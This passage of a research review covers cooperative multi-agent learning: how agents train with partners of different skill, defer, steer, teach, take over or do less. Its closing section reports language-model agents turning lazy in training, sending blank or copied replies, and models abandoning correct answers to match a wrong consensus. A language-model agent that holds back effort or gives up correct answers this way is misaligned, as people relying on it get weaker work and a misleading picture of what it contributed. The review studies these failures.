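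A preference for safe actions can also be an advantage. Panait and colleagues note that relative overgeneralization may trade the best possible result for robustness, which some tasks need more. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained agents to be cautious about what their partners might do. In a game where two chasers try to catch a runner, the cautious chasers did slightly worse than ordinary ones in training, but better and more consistently with unfamiliar partners. An agent that will meet many kinds of partner may do well to give up some of its best score for this robustness.

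### Mediocre stable states in competition

Competing agents can also stay at a low level, but for a different reason. In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack wrote about mediocre stable states in competitive coevolution, where players evolve by playing against one another. In these states, the players keep adapting to their opponents without getting better at the game. One player may learn a trap, the other may learn a way around it, and the first may then learn a new trap that works only against that defence. Each may still win half its games, as two grandmasters or two beginners would, so the results do not show whether either has improved.

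Wiegand calls this "mediocre objective stasis", because the players' behaviour may keep changing while their real skill stays the same. Wiegand considers it unlikely, and perhaps impossible, in the cooperative systems the dissertation studies, where the agents' shared reward also measures how well they do the task. If a pair in the climbing game is stuck earning 7, anyone who knows that 11 is possible can see that the pair could do better.

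Collusion can produce a similar standstill when one learner is supposed to challenge another. Sklar, Blair and Pollack studied human students and software tutors that learn from each other, and warned that such pairs can collude and settle into poor equilibria. For instance, a tutor rewarded for its student's correct answers could ask only questions the student can already answer, so that both would score well but the student would learn nothing new.

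## Training with partners of many skill levels, including humans

An agent that trains with partners of many skill levels could learn a conditional policy, which plays simply with weak partners and at full strength with strong ones, or a compromise policy, which plays the same way with all of them. The conditional policy earns more reward if the agent can recognise its partner. The compromise policy is easier to learn, because the agent needs only one way of playing and doesn't have to work out who its partner is.

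Researchers have studied training with partners of many skill levels mostly in Overcooked. Agents trained this way usually do better with people and other imperfect partners than self-play agents do. Few researchers have measured how well these agents do with experts, where a compromise between playing well with weak partners and playing well with strong ones would hurt performance most.

### Learning from a model of human play

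Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population, and agents trained with a network that imitates people. They had about 16 recorded human games for each of five kitchens. They split the games in half and trained one imitator on each half. They trained the third group of agents with the first imitator and tested every agent with the second, which they called the human proxy.

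The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even an imitator in the same position. The agent trained with the first imitator did much better with the proxy than they did.

Some of the self-play agents' drop in score was unavoidable, because the proxy is a weaker player than they are. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy. This agent scored lower with the proxy than two self-play agents did together, and the difference roughly measures the proxy's weakness. The self-play agents scored far lower still with the proxy, because they were poorly suited to playing with it.

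The researchers then paired 60 people with one agent each. The agent trained with the imitator scored best in three kitchens and roughly tied for best in the other two. Its overall lead over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01) was statistically significant, but smaller than it had been with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning the self-play agents' habits. In the cramped kitchen, for example, a self-play agent carrying soup kept to one route even when a person was standing in it, and the people, who were the weaker partners, learned to keep out of the way.

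In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the upper pot and stood waiting there for soup while the person filled the lower one. The agent trained with the imitator used whichever pot suited the situation. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it tended to follow the direction the person chose when it was carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when it was taking a plate to collect soup. Its play therefore depended on what its partner was doing, but it had no reason to learn to judge a partner's skill, because it had trained with only one imitator.

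In one starting position, this agent let the human model do most of the hard work. Carroll and colleagues thought this happened because reinforcement learning had not worked well there.

This experiment comes close to a direct test of playing down, because the learner already had some skill from self-play when it started training with a weaker partner. But the main results do not include its score with a copy of itself or with a self-play agent after that training, so they cannot show whether it lost any of its initial skill.

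A human proxy is also an imperfect substitute for people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded human and proxy games by each player's share of the onions and deliveries. The proxy games covered only part of the range found in the human games. An agent that does well with a proxy may therefore still meet human partners whose style it has never seen.

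### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues wanted partners of varied skill without collecting any human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Each starts from different random weights, so they can arrive at different conventions.
2. Save three versions of each agent: the untrained one, the one that earned about half the final reward, and the finished one.
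3. Freeze these 96 versions and train a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each game, so that it learns the best response to the whole pool.

A third of the new agent's partners cannot play at all, and another third are mediocre. The agent remembers the current game, so it could in principle learn to recognise which kind of partner it is playing with.

To test whether the weaker versions mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the 32 finished partners. The table shows the average number of soups each agent and its test partner delivered per game across five kitchens.

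| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Mixed group of self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The weaker versions made a large difference. Giving the finished partners different kinds of network helped less, raising the score with the human proxy from 4.7 to 7.0. Using more partners also helped, but added little beyond 32. The full method scored 8.4 with the proxy when it used four self-play agents, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

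The bottom row suggests that training with weak partners can add to an agent's abilities. An untrained partner acts more or less at random, so the agent trained with all three versions must have done most of the work for its 8.6 soups. The agent trained only with finished partners delivered almost nothing when paired with an untrained one.

The most important number for the question of playing down is missing, because Strouse and colleagues give no separate score for finished partners. Their mixed group contained 20 untrained, 20 half-trained and 20 finished agents. If its untrained members did about as well as those in the bottom row, the other 40 averaged

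(3 × 11.2 − 8.6) / 2 = 12.5

soups with the agent trained on all versions. The same sum gives about 9.9 for the agent trained with finished partners only. Training with weak partners therefore seems to have helped with trained partners as a whole.

Training with weak partners may still have hurt the agent's performance with the best ones. For example, the agent trained on all versions might have delivered 12.5 soups a game with both half-trained and finished partners, while the other agent delivered 5.7 with half-trained partners and 14 with finished ones. These figures are invented, but they fit the published averages. If they were right, training with weak partners would have reduced deliveries with finished partners by 1.5 soups a game. Other figures that fit equally well would mean no reduction.

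Strouse and colleagues also asked 114 people to play 20 one-minute games each with a changing set of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, with a human model, or only with fully trained partners (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although its lead over the agent trained with a human model was narrow (p = 0.047).

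In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. This flexibility suits a human partner, but it doesn't prove that the agent recognised who it was playing with, because a single policy that compromises between different partners could also use both pots.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent even did better than the agent trained with a human model when each played with the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether an imitator helps simply because it acts less predictably and so exposes the learner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training had not helped much. Strouse and colleagues' result makes this explanation more plausible, because their training partners were varied but not modelled on people.

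### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

A strong agent can also limit how far its play departs from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and need one another's support to make progress. In the no-press version they cannot talk, so they must show their intentions through their moves.

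The agents learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from a network that imitates human players. In simplified form, each agent maximises

expected score − λ × (distance from the human policy)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary self-play, and a very large λ produces an agent that imitates human play. Values in between let the agent improve on human play while remaining understandable to people.

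In a Diplomacy tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts, two versions of the agent ranked first and third on a rating scale like the one used in chess. The agent could therefore stay close to human play and still beat most humans. The ranking does not show whether the two versions played differently with beginners, and because Diplomacy is partly competitive, beginners' mistakes could have helped the agent.

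### Why one policy may become a compromise

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent trained as the best response to a whole pool tends to settle on a fixed, general way of playing. The paper illustrates this with a 16-round guessing game. One agent, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter from A to D. The other, Bob, sees the letter and guesses the number. The pair gains a point for a right guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and either agent can pass for no points. Bob learns the true number after each round. Every Alice has its own code, so a letter that means 1 from one Alice may mean 3 from another.

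Suppose each letter stands for a different number and all such codes are equally common. A Bob that ignores earlier rounds will guess right a quarter of the time and lose half a point per guess on average, so its best policy is to pass every time and score 0. A Bob that remembers earlier rounds can pass the first time it sees each of three letters, work out the fourth by elimination, and score about 13.

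A policy that adapts to its partner is clearly better, but training did not reliably produce one. Ni and colleagues trained a single agent as a best response to a pool of partners. When the pool was small, this agent did about as well as one built to identify its partner, but it fell behind as the pool grew.

Their alternative is to train several specialists and switch between them. They first group partners by how well they play together, using the similarity score

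s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)]

The numerator includes both orders because the two players may start in different positions. Two Hanabi agents that score 23.97 with copies of themselves but 2.52 with each other would have a similarity of only 0.11. Ni and colleagues then train one best response for each group.

During a game, one network per group predicts the partner's next task, such as fetching an onion, and so does a general network trained on all the groups. The agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's. It can change specialist at every step, and its scores fell when it was made to choose less often.

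In Overcooked, the switching agent matched or beat the single best response in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In the hardest kitchen, both improved as the training pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but the switching agent improved more.

Ni and colleagues gave each partner in these tests small extra rewards for different actions, such as picking up plates or putting things on counters. The partners therefore differed in their habits, but none was deliberately weak. The results support the idea that a single policy may not adapt enough, though they do not measure how it divides its effort between beginners and experts.

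### Estimating a partner's skill

PECAN, a method introduced by Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023), sorts saved versions of self-play agents into low-, medium- and high-skill groups according to how long they had trained. It then creates new partners by mixing the policies within a group in random proportions. The researchers also added a fourth group, containing only a copy of the learning agent, to improve that agent's play with itself.

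Training draws partners more often from the groups with which the agent scores worst. With the published settings, the worst-scoring group supplies the partner 64% of the time, the next 27%, the third 8% and the best 1%. If the low-skill group scores worst, as seems likely, the agent trains with very weak partners 64% of the time. In the worked example from the previous section, a compromise policy no longer used the hard convention once about 54% of partners were weak.

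PECAN lets the agent avoid that compromise. A separate network uses up to three earlier games with the same partner to classify the partner's skill as low, medium or high. The agent receives this label at the start of the next game and can adjust its play to match.

Lou and colleagues tested whether the agent adjusted its play to its partner's label by giving it false labels. With a random label, its score with the human proxy fell considerably. When the label identified the proxy as a copy of the agent, it did very badly. The agent's weights and partner were the same in each test, so only the label can explain the difference. This is good evidence of a conditional policy, although the researchers ran the test in only one kitchen.

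Removing the label lowered scores with the human proxy by an average of 14.4 points, and removing the mixed partners lowered them by 18.1. In a two-pot kitchen, the full agent took 57% of its soups from one pot and 43% from the other, and served 12.25 dishes. An agent trained on a similar pool without these additions took 89% from one pot and served 6.75. PECAN did better than earlier methods in tests with 15 people.

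The very poor result with the copy label suggests that the agent had learned a separate way of playing with itself. The published results do not include its score with an actual copy, so we can't tell how much worse it played with itself because of so much training with weaker partners.

### Adapting during a game

PECAN updates its label only between games, which is too late if the partner changes halfway through. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, which updates its estimate of the partner's type after every action. TALENTS first learns from recorded games to sort behaviour into a few types. It then trains the agent with artificial partners of each type and gives the agent each partner's type.

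In a new game, the agent has to infer the type itself. Each type predicts what the partner will do next, and the agent lowers a type's weight when its prediction is poor:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−η × loss)

Here η sets how quickly the weights change. After each update, the method takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among all *K* types. No type's weight can then fall below α/*K*, so the agent never rules one out.

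That small share helps the agent adjust when its partner changes. Suppose there are four types with a minimum weight of 1% each, η is 1, and the right type's loss is 0.5 lower than the others' at every step. If the partner switches type, the new type's weight overtakes the old one's after about ten steps. Without the minimum, a type that had been wrong for 100 steps would need about 100 more to recover. In a test that replaced the partner halfway through a game, an agent without the minimum failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

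The kitchens in this study were harder than the usual ones, with two recipes, three cooking stations and bonuses for speed. The researchers built one pool in the style of Fictitious Co-Play and another from agents with different preferences. All the test partners were new agents of the second kind. The next table compares TALENTS with a single best response to the same pool.

| Kitchen | TALENTS, Fictitious Co-Play pool | Single best response, same pool | TALENTS, preference pool | Single best response, same pool |
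|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 710 | 427 | 842 | 470 |
| Hallway | 636 | 366 | 643 | 454 |
| Ring | 596 | 289 | 648 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 34 | 56 | 57 | 79 |

TALENTS won easily in most cases. In the ring kitchen, its lead almost disappeared when the training partners resembled the test partners, so the choice of training partners can matter as much as the ability to switch.

TALENTS lost in Forced Coordination, where each cook depends completely on the other. According to the researchers, the agent met many ineffective partners in training and rarely earned a reward with them, so it became less skilled at the task itself. Its training also favoured the partners it scored worst with, so it practised even more with ineffective ones.

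If that explanation is right, a conditional policy does not fully protect an agent from weak partners. The agent may know exactly which kind of partner it has and still play badly with a good one because it has had too little useful practice. Since the agent started untrained, this would be a failure to acquire skill rather than capability regression. The evidence is fairly weak. The single best response did better with all three pools the researchers tried, but each time by less than twice the standard error of the difference. They also did not retest the agents with expert partners alone.

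In a study with 119 people, TALENTS achieved higher team scores than both the single best response and another method that generates artificial partners. The game runs at ten steps a second, but people manage only three or four actions in that time, so the researchers slowed all the agents down to make it playable. They acknowledge that this may have interfered with the agents' long-term planning. The designers imposed this limit, and the agents would have no lasting loss once it was removed.

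### Rewarding an agent for having several ways to play

An agent that can play in several ways may still end up playing the same way with every partner. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) addresses this problem in agents with two levels. The upper level chooses one of five or six modes of play, and the lower level chooses the actions. If both levels learn only from the score, the modes often become nearly identical.

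Their remedy is an extra reward for making the modes different:

KL( π(action | situation, mode) ‖ π(action | situation) )

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In this formula, it compares the agent's action probabilities in the current mode with their average over all modes. If those probabilities are the same in every mode, the reward is zero. If the agent has two equally common modes that never lead to the same action, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers reduce the weight of this reward during training so that the agent does not keep pursuing variety for its own sake.

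The pool contained 16 self-play partners at various stages of training, and the tests used new partners produced in the same way. In the cramped kitchen, the new agent averaged 173 points, compared with 138 for one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. In Forced Coordination, the averages were 44 and 37. The Fictitious Co-Play agent's score there also depended more on how long its partner had trained, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across early, intermediate and finished partners, compared with 3.9 for the new agent.

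The comparison may also understate how well Fictitious Co-Play can perform. Ahmad and colleagues trained every agent for 10 million steps, while Strouse and colleagues used a billion. The new method clearly learned faster, but longer training might have reduced its lead.

Ahmad and colleagues also had 24 people play with their agent and with an earlier two-level agent. Teams with the new agent scored higher in all five kitchens, such as 118 against 80 in the cramped kitchen and 35 against 20 in Forced Coordination. In recorded sessions, the agent's modes matched different patterns of human movement, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise round the ring, which is evidence that it adapted to style. The scores with artificial partners are averaged over beginners, intermediates and experts, so they do not show whether the agent also adapted to skill.

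### When varied partners made no difference

LeRoy and Kolb (2026), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found no benefit from training with varied teammates. In their game, planes with a wide view look for a moving target, and drones with a narrow view and limited energy intercept it. Their method, Rotating Policy Training, gave each plane and drone three policies that learned with different algorithms. After each game, every agent switched to one of its three policies at random. For comparison, they trained another team by self-play with IPPO, the standard algorithm that did badly with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi.

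The researchers then placed one agent from each method among teammates trained with a fourth algorithm. Both kinds of team averaged about 140 points, compared with about 150 in training. The rotating agents had needed three times as much training in total to reach these scores.

The difference is probably due to the game, since good play in Hanabi depends heavily on what each hint means. A plane and a drone have different abilities, which largely determine who should do what, so there are fewer arbitrary conventions on which partners can differ.

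LeRoy and Kolb varied the teammates' learning algorithms but did not deliberately vary their skill, so they did not test exposure to weak partners. The unfamiliar teammates also contributed to the 140 points, which could have hidden a difference between the two methods. Their result is still a reason not to assume that every agent needs a varied pool of partners.

### Which studies tested agents with strong partners

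In all the studies below, the agent's weights changed during training but not during testing. Only Carroll and colleagues took an agent that already had some skill and trained it with a weaker partner.

| Study | Partners in training | Separate score with strong partners |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Copies of itself, then one human model | None in the main results |
| Strouse and colleagues | 96 agents, from untrained to finished | None; finished partners appear only in a mixed average |
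| Lou and colleagues | Three skill levels and a copy of itself | None; tests used a human proxy and people |
| TALENTS | Artificial partners of several types | None; test partners varied in competence |
| Ni and colleagues | Ten agents with different habits | Trained partners only, but no deliberately weak ones in training |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 16 agents at several stages of training | None; the average covers three skill levels |
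| LeRoy and Kolb | Teammates using three learning algorithms | Trained teammates only, but no deliberate variation in skill |

An agent can score well on average and still underperform with strong partners. In the earlier worked example, an agent that always played simply had a better average than one that always played hard, but it gave up 3.5 points in every game with a strong partner.

An agent's behaviour with a weak partner is also not enough to distinguish a conditional policy from a compromise. Both may play simply with a weak partner, and they differ only with a strong one.

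Researchers could easily use Overcooked to measure how much training with weak partners lowers an agent's scores with experts. They would train one agent with experts only and another with partners of all levels, then test both with experts neither had met. Strouse and colleagues already had both agents and the 20 fully trained test partners, so they would only have had to report the scores with those partners separately.

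## Defer, steer, take over or do less

Once a strong agent has worked out what its partner can do, it can *defer* and follow the partner's convention, *steer* the partner towards a better one, *take over* the partner's share of the work, or *do less* and leave the work to the partner. Each of these can be the best response to some partner. Deferring to a partner who plays simply is right if that partner can't do anything else, but if the partner is strong enough for the hard convention, deferring loses 3.5 points a game in the earlier payoff example.

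### Why agents learn to defer

Methods such as Fictitious Co-Play train a new agent with a pool of frozen partners that each keep to one convention. Sriraman and colleagues argue that this turns the agent into a follower. The agent can't get such a partner to switch conventions, so it loses reward by trying to lead and gains nothing later. It learns to recognise the partner's convention and join in, even when that convention earns little reward. It then does the same with a partner who could have switched to a better convention.

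A new chef faces a similar choice. The chef can safely fit in with how the cooks already divide the tasks. Reassigning the tasks might get the food out faster, but only if the cooks have the skills for their new jobs. A chef who had only worked with inflexible cooks would have no reason to try reassigning them.

The proposed remedy, ConventionPlay, expands the training pool with partners that can follow several conventions but not all of them. Creating these partners first requires identifying which conventions exist.

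### Finding conventions in a cross-play table

ConventionPlay starts with 30 or 40 agents trained separately by self-play and records the score of every pair. Suppose four of them play a game in which partners must meet at the same landmark, with these results:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

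A and B have identical rows, and so do C and D. The table therefore contains two conventions, one worth 10 points and one worth 6, and the scores alone are enough to find them. Real tables are noisier, so Sriraman and colleagues tried two ways of finding the groups. One puts agents with similar rows together. The other looks for two smaller matrices, Z and W, that approximately reproduce the table X:

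X ≈ Z W Zᵀ

Each row of Z shows how strongly an agent belongs to each convention, and the diagonal of W shows the reward for each convention. In this example, A and B would have the row (1, 0), C and D would have (0, 1), and W would have 10 and 6 on its diagonal.

The matrix version assumes that any two agents with the same convention can work together, which is wrong for tasks where the partners need different roles and nothing in the game indicates who should take which. Two cooks may agree that one should chop and the other fry, and still both start chopping. The researchers also had to choose the number of conventions in advance, which they did using their knowledge of each game.

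Self-play may find some conventions much more often than others. Researchers built a game with four equally valuable conventions. Two of them could be carried out with only one action each, the third with two and the fourth with six. Most self-play agents ended up with the six-action convention because it was the easiest to find by chance, so an agent trained with them had little practice with the rare conventions. When the researchers gave each convention an equal share of the training games, the agent earned up to 40% more with partners spread evenly across the four. If the best convention in a game is hard to discover, an agent could end up with a simpler one just because it rarely met the better one.

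### Three levels of agents

The self-play agents form level 0, and each follows one convention. To make a level 1 agent, the researchers choose at least two conventions, but never all of them, and train the agent as the best response to level 0 agents that follow them. It can adapt to any of the chosen conventions but has had no practice with the others. The level 2 agent, the one the researchers want to use, trains with partners from both lower levels and has to work out during the game what each of them can do.

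Suppose a partner starts with a convention worth 6 points and can switch to one worth 8, but not to the best one, worth 10. A follower would settle for 6. A good level 2 agent would try the convention worth 10, see that the partner does not respond, and then move the pair to the one worth 8. The agent learns to test partners because doing so raises the average score over the whole pool. The researchers do not reward it for influencing its partner.

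### Results with fixed and adaptable partners

Sriraman and colleagues used three games. One was the matching game described earlier, now with eight actions. In another, the agents had to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, two agents passed an object back and forth and could manufacture it in five ways, each needing different tools.

For each partner, the table shows the share of the achievable reward that the agents earned when every convention had a different value. The adaptable partners were new level 1 agents, and the scripted partners were simple programs. In the matching game, for example, a scripted partner repeated one action until the agent tried a particular alternative, then switched to it permanently.

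| Game | Fixed partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay | Scripted partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Scripted partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 95% | 86% | 39% | 81% | 49% | 51% |
| Landmarks | 87% | 97% | 75% | 91% | 63% | 78% |
| Task-Relay | 53% | 63% | 18% | 67% | 28% | 68% |

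The matching game supports the diagnosis best. Fictitious Co-Play earned almost the maximum possible reward with fixed partners, but less than half the maximum possible with adaptable ones. ConventionPlay did much better with adaptable partners but lost some reward with fixed ones, where its tests were wasted. With scripted partners, however, its lead in this game was negligible.

Other methods also did better at leading than following, or the reverse. In the matching game, MEP, which trains with an especially varied pool of partners, earned 64% of the achievable reward with adaptable partners, the best result apart from ConventionPlay's, but only 56% with fixed partners.

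In Task-Relay, two adaptable agents could get stuck because each waited for the other to choose a way of making the object. SyKLRBR also trains with adaptable partners but does not limit which conventions those partners can follow. It earned only 4% of the achievable reward with the adaptable test partners. Fictitious Co-Play's 18% is an average over five training runs that differed widely, so it is only a rough estimate. When all five ways of making the object gave the same reward, Fictitious Co-Play reached 85% and ConventionPlay 86%.

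The partners in these experiments were weak because they knew only some conventions, not because they were clumsy or slow, and none of them was a person. The level 2 agents also started untrained. The results therefore show how to train an agent to look for a better convention, but not whether an agent that already knows one would keep it after long training with weak partners.

### Robots that lead people and yield to them

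People may know less about a task than a robot does and still have firm views on how to do it. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its forward sensor can then see the way. A person who doesn't know this may prefer to turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table does not move.

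The robot's decision depends on its estimate of the person's adaptability, α, which is the probability that a person who disagrees with the robot will switch to its plan at the next step. In the robot's model, α can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose the robot starts by treating these values as equally likely, so the average is 0.5. In a simplified version of the calculation, the average rises to 0.75 if the person switches and falls to 0.25 if the person refuses. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. The robot starts with the better plan and keeps to it while the person seems likely to switch to it. Otherwise, the robot switches to the person's plan and helps carry the table the worse way.

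The researchers tested this online with 69 people, who chose their moves by clicking buttons and watched videos of the outcome. All of them initially preferred the worse plan. The better plan was eventually used by 57% of those who worked with the adaptive robot, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preferences by swapping roles with them (p = 0.036). A third robot never gave way, so everyone who worked with it had to switch plans to finish. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than this third one (p = 0.048).

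A robot can misjudge how adaptable a person is when it relies on very little evidence. In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot assumed that people responded only to the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept swapping plans, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When the person went back to the original plan, the robot mistook this for willingness to follow its last move. Looking back over three steps helped the robot recognise that the person was sticking to a preference.

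In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues had 51 people steer a real robot arm with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. After each person chose which bottle to pick up first, the researchers made the other bottle the better choice. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people went for the better bottle on the final attempt. With a robot that always followed the person, 15 of 17 went for the worse bottle on every attempt.

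The person could not physically stop the robot arm, so a robot rewarded only for the task would have ignored the joystick. The researchers therefore subtracted 0.32 points for each step in which the robot openly disagreed with the person. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, so the extra point could offset about three steps of disagreement. People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always went for the better bottle (p = 0.010), and not significantly more or less than the obedient one.

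The table-carrying robot accommodates a stubborn person when it yields, because the table would otherwise stay where it is. When the robot arm yields, the task score falls from 11 to 10, so yielding counts as accommodation only if the pair's result includes the person's trust. Yielding could not cause capability regression in either experiment, because the robots followed plans computed in advance and could return to the better plan with the next person.

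### When to teach a teammate

A strong agent may also play below its best to teach a weaker partner. *To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010) works out when this is worthwhile. In its example, an old robot that can't be reprogrammed collects cans from two beaches, always choosing the one with the higher average haul so far. A newer robot takes turns with it, knows how good each beach is, and can also reach a third, better beach. The old robot sees how many cans the newer one brings back and includes them in its averages.

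Suppose the best beach yields 10 cans on average and the other two yield 9 and 5. The old robot has visited each of its beaches once and was unlucky, finding 6 cans at the better one and 7 at the worse one. It will therefore go to the worse beach next. With one turn left for each robot, the new robot can go to the best beach, for an expected total of 10 + 5 = 15. Or it can go to the beach that yields 9. If it brings back more than 8 cans, the old robot's average for that beach rises above 7 and the old robot goes there too. If the chance of this is just over one half, the expected total is just over

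9 + (½ × 9) + (½ × 5) = 16

In general, when each robot has one turn left, teaching pays if

cost of the demonstration < chance that the learner switches × gain from switching

Here the cost is 1 can and the gain from switching is 4, so teaching pays if the chance is above 25%.

Stone and Kraus also proved that the teacher should never demonstrate the learner's worst option or one that the learner is about to choose anyway. Having more turns left doesn't always make teaching more worthwhile. If the learner is likely to collect less than it expected from the worse beach, it will correct itself, and the teacher can keep collecting from the best one.

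Teaching was rarely the best choice in their calculations. In one example with 15 turns left, it was optimal in only 1,300 of 81,600 possible situations, or about 1.6%. Some of those situations would hardly ever occur, so the share of turns on which a teacher would demonstrate could be different. The example also assumes that the teacher knows all the averages and exactly how the learner chooses. A teacher that had to find these out would have a harder decision.

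*Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) extended this work to partners who act at the same time. In the climbing game described earlier, an agent that leads its partner to a better action can lose points at first. Suppose the pair is stuck on *b*, which gives 7 points a round, and the partner always plays the best reply to the agent's last action. If the agent switches to *a*, the pair gets −30 once and then 11 in every later round. That is 37 points less in the first round and 4 more in each round afterwards, so the pair comes out ahead after ten more rounds. If the pair is stuck on *c*, which gives 5 points a round, the same switch loses only 5 points, and the pair makes them up in the next round.

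### Taking over

If an agent can do most of the task itself, it may be better off keeping an unskilled partner out of the way. In *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024) gave two players control of one simulated cheetah, with one moving the rear legs and the other the front legs. Both players earned the same reward for running forwards and could see the position of every joint, but neither could see the other's commands.

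Their method, NeuPL-JPSRO, trained the players in 16 rounds. In each round, each player learned a best response to a mixture of its partner's earlier policies. A single network stored all these policies, and the method penalised changes to the older ones so that new training would not overwrite them.

In the early rounds, the rear player lifted the front of the body off the ground so that the unskilled front player disrupted the run less. This earned the most reward the pair could get at the time. In later rounds, the front player also learned to run, and the two began to work together. By the last round, their average reward was higher than that of players trained together by self-play and similar to that of a good program controlling the whole body.

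Taking over therefore did not leave this pair stuck at a low level, because the front player kept learning and the rear player kept responding to what it had learned. The rear player would have had no reason to stop lifting a partner that never improved.

Liu and colleagues also trained a policy for the rear player that could be paired with any of the front player's earlier versions. It tested its partner during the run, then either controlled the whole body or cooperated, depending on what the partner could do. This conditional policy is evidence that an agent can learn to take over without forgetting how to cooperate. However, the evidence comes from watching recorded runs, and the researchers do not report separate scores for skilled and unskilled partners. Both players also started untrained, so the experiment does not show what happens to an expert runner that has to compensate for a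 beginner for a long time.

### Doing less

When two agents share a reward, either can earn it while the other does the work. Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a likely case of this in Overcooked. They trained two agents together and saved one after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 games. They then froze these three versions and trained a new student agent from scratch with each, repeating the experiment with five random starting points.

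The student learned from the team's reward, but the researchers also recorded which agent delivered each soup and so earned the reward. For most of training, the team's reward was highest with the least trained teammate, but the student working with it earned almost nothing itself. By the end, the team did about as well with the teammate saved after 5,000 games, and the student earned more than it did with either of the other two.

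This student began as a novice and as the weaker partner, so its failure to gain a skill in this experiment is no evidence that a strong agent forgets how to play when it meets a weak one.

The least trained teammate may not have been the weakest when paired with the student. Its team was ahead from the beginning, when the student could not yet do anything useful. Perhaps its original partner was still poor after 2,000 games, so it had learned to do the whole job alone. The later versions may have come to rely on a competent partner, which the student was not. If so, the student paired with the least trained teammate had little to gain from learning, because its first clumsy attempts would mostly have got in the way of a teammate already delivering soup.

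The student may also have been more useful than its own reward suggests. An agent that filled the pots while its teammate served the soup would earn no reward of its own, even though the team needed its work. The researchers could have tested whether the student was idle by replacing it with an agent that stood still and measuring how much the team's score fell.

In another experiment, closer to the question of playing down, Bhati and colleagues trained a student with the most skilled teammate first, then the medium one, and finally the least skilled. The student earned some reward of its own in the first two stages but gave it up in the last, while the team's total reward rose above that of a team whose student met the same teammates in the opposite order. So an agent with some skill did start doing less when it got a less trained partner. They did not put the student back with the most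 skilled teammate afterwards, so nobody knows whether this was accommodation or capability regression.

### Lazy agents in teams of language models

Researchers call an agent lazy if it contributes little to its team while receiving the same reward as the others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how developers train teams of language models, lists this among five recurring failures. Models can also do less without any such training. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) found that two of three models often gave up correct answers when simulated colleagues agreed on a wrong one.

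*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines laziness that develops during training. In the system studied, one agent plans how to solve a maths problem and checks progress, while another carries out the reasoning. Both agents use the same weights and differ only in their instructions, so neither is more capable.

The researchers measured an agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and checking how much the next message changed. Both agents influenced the solution substantially before training, but the reasoning agent had much less influence afterward. It often sent a blank reply or repeated what the planner had written, so the planner did nearly all the work.

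The table shows the team's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems.

| Team | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% |
| After ordinary training | 74.4% |
| After ordinary training, with an instruction not to give trivial replies | 75.6% |
| After training with the researchers' new method | 78.4% |

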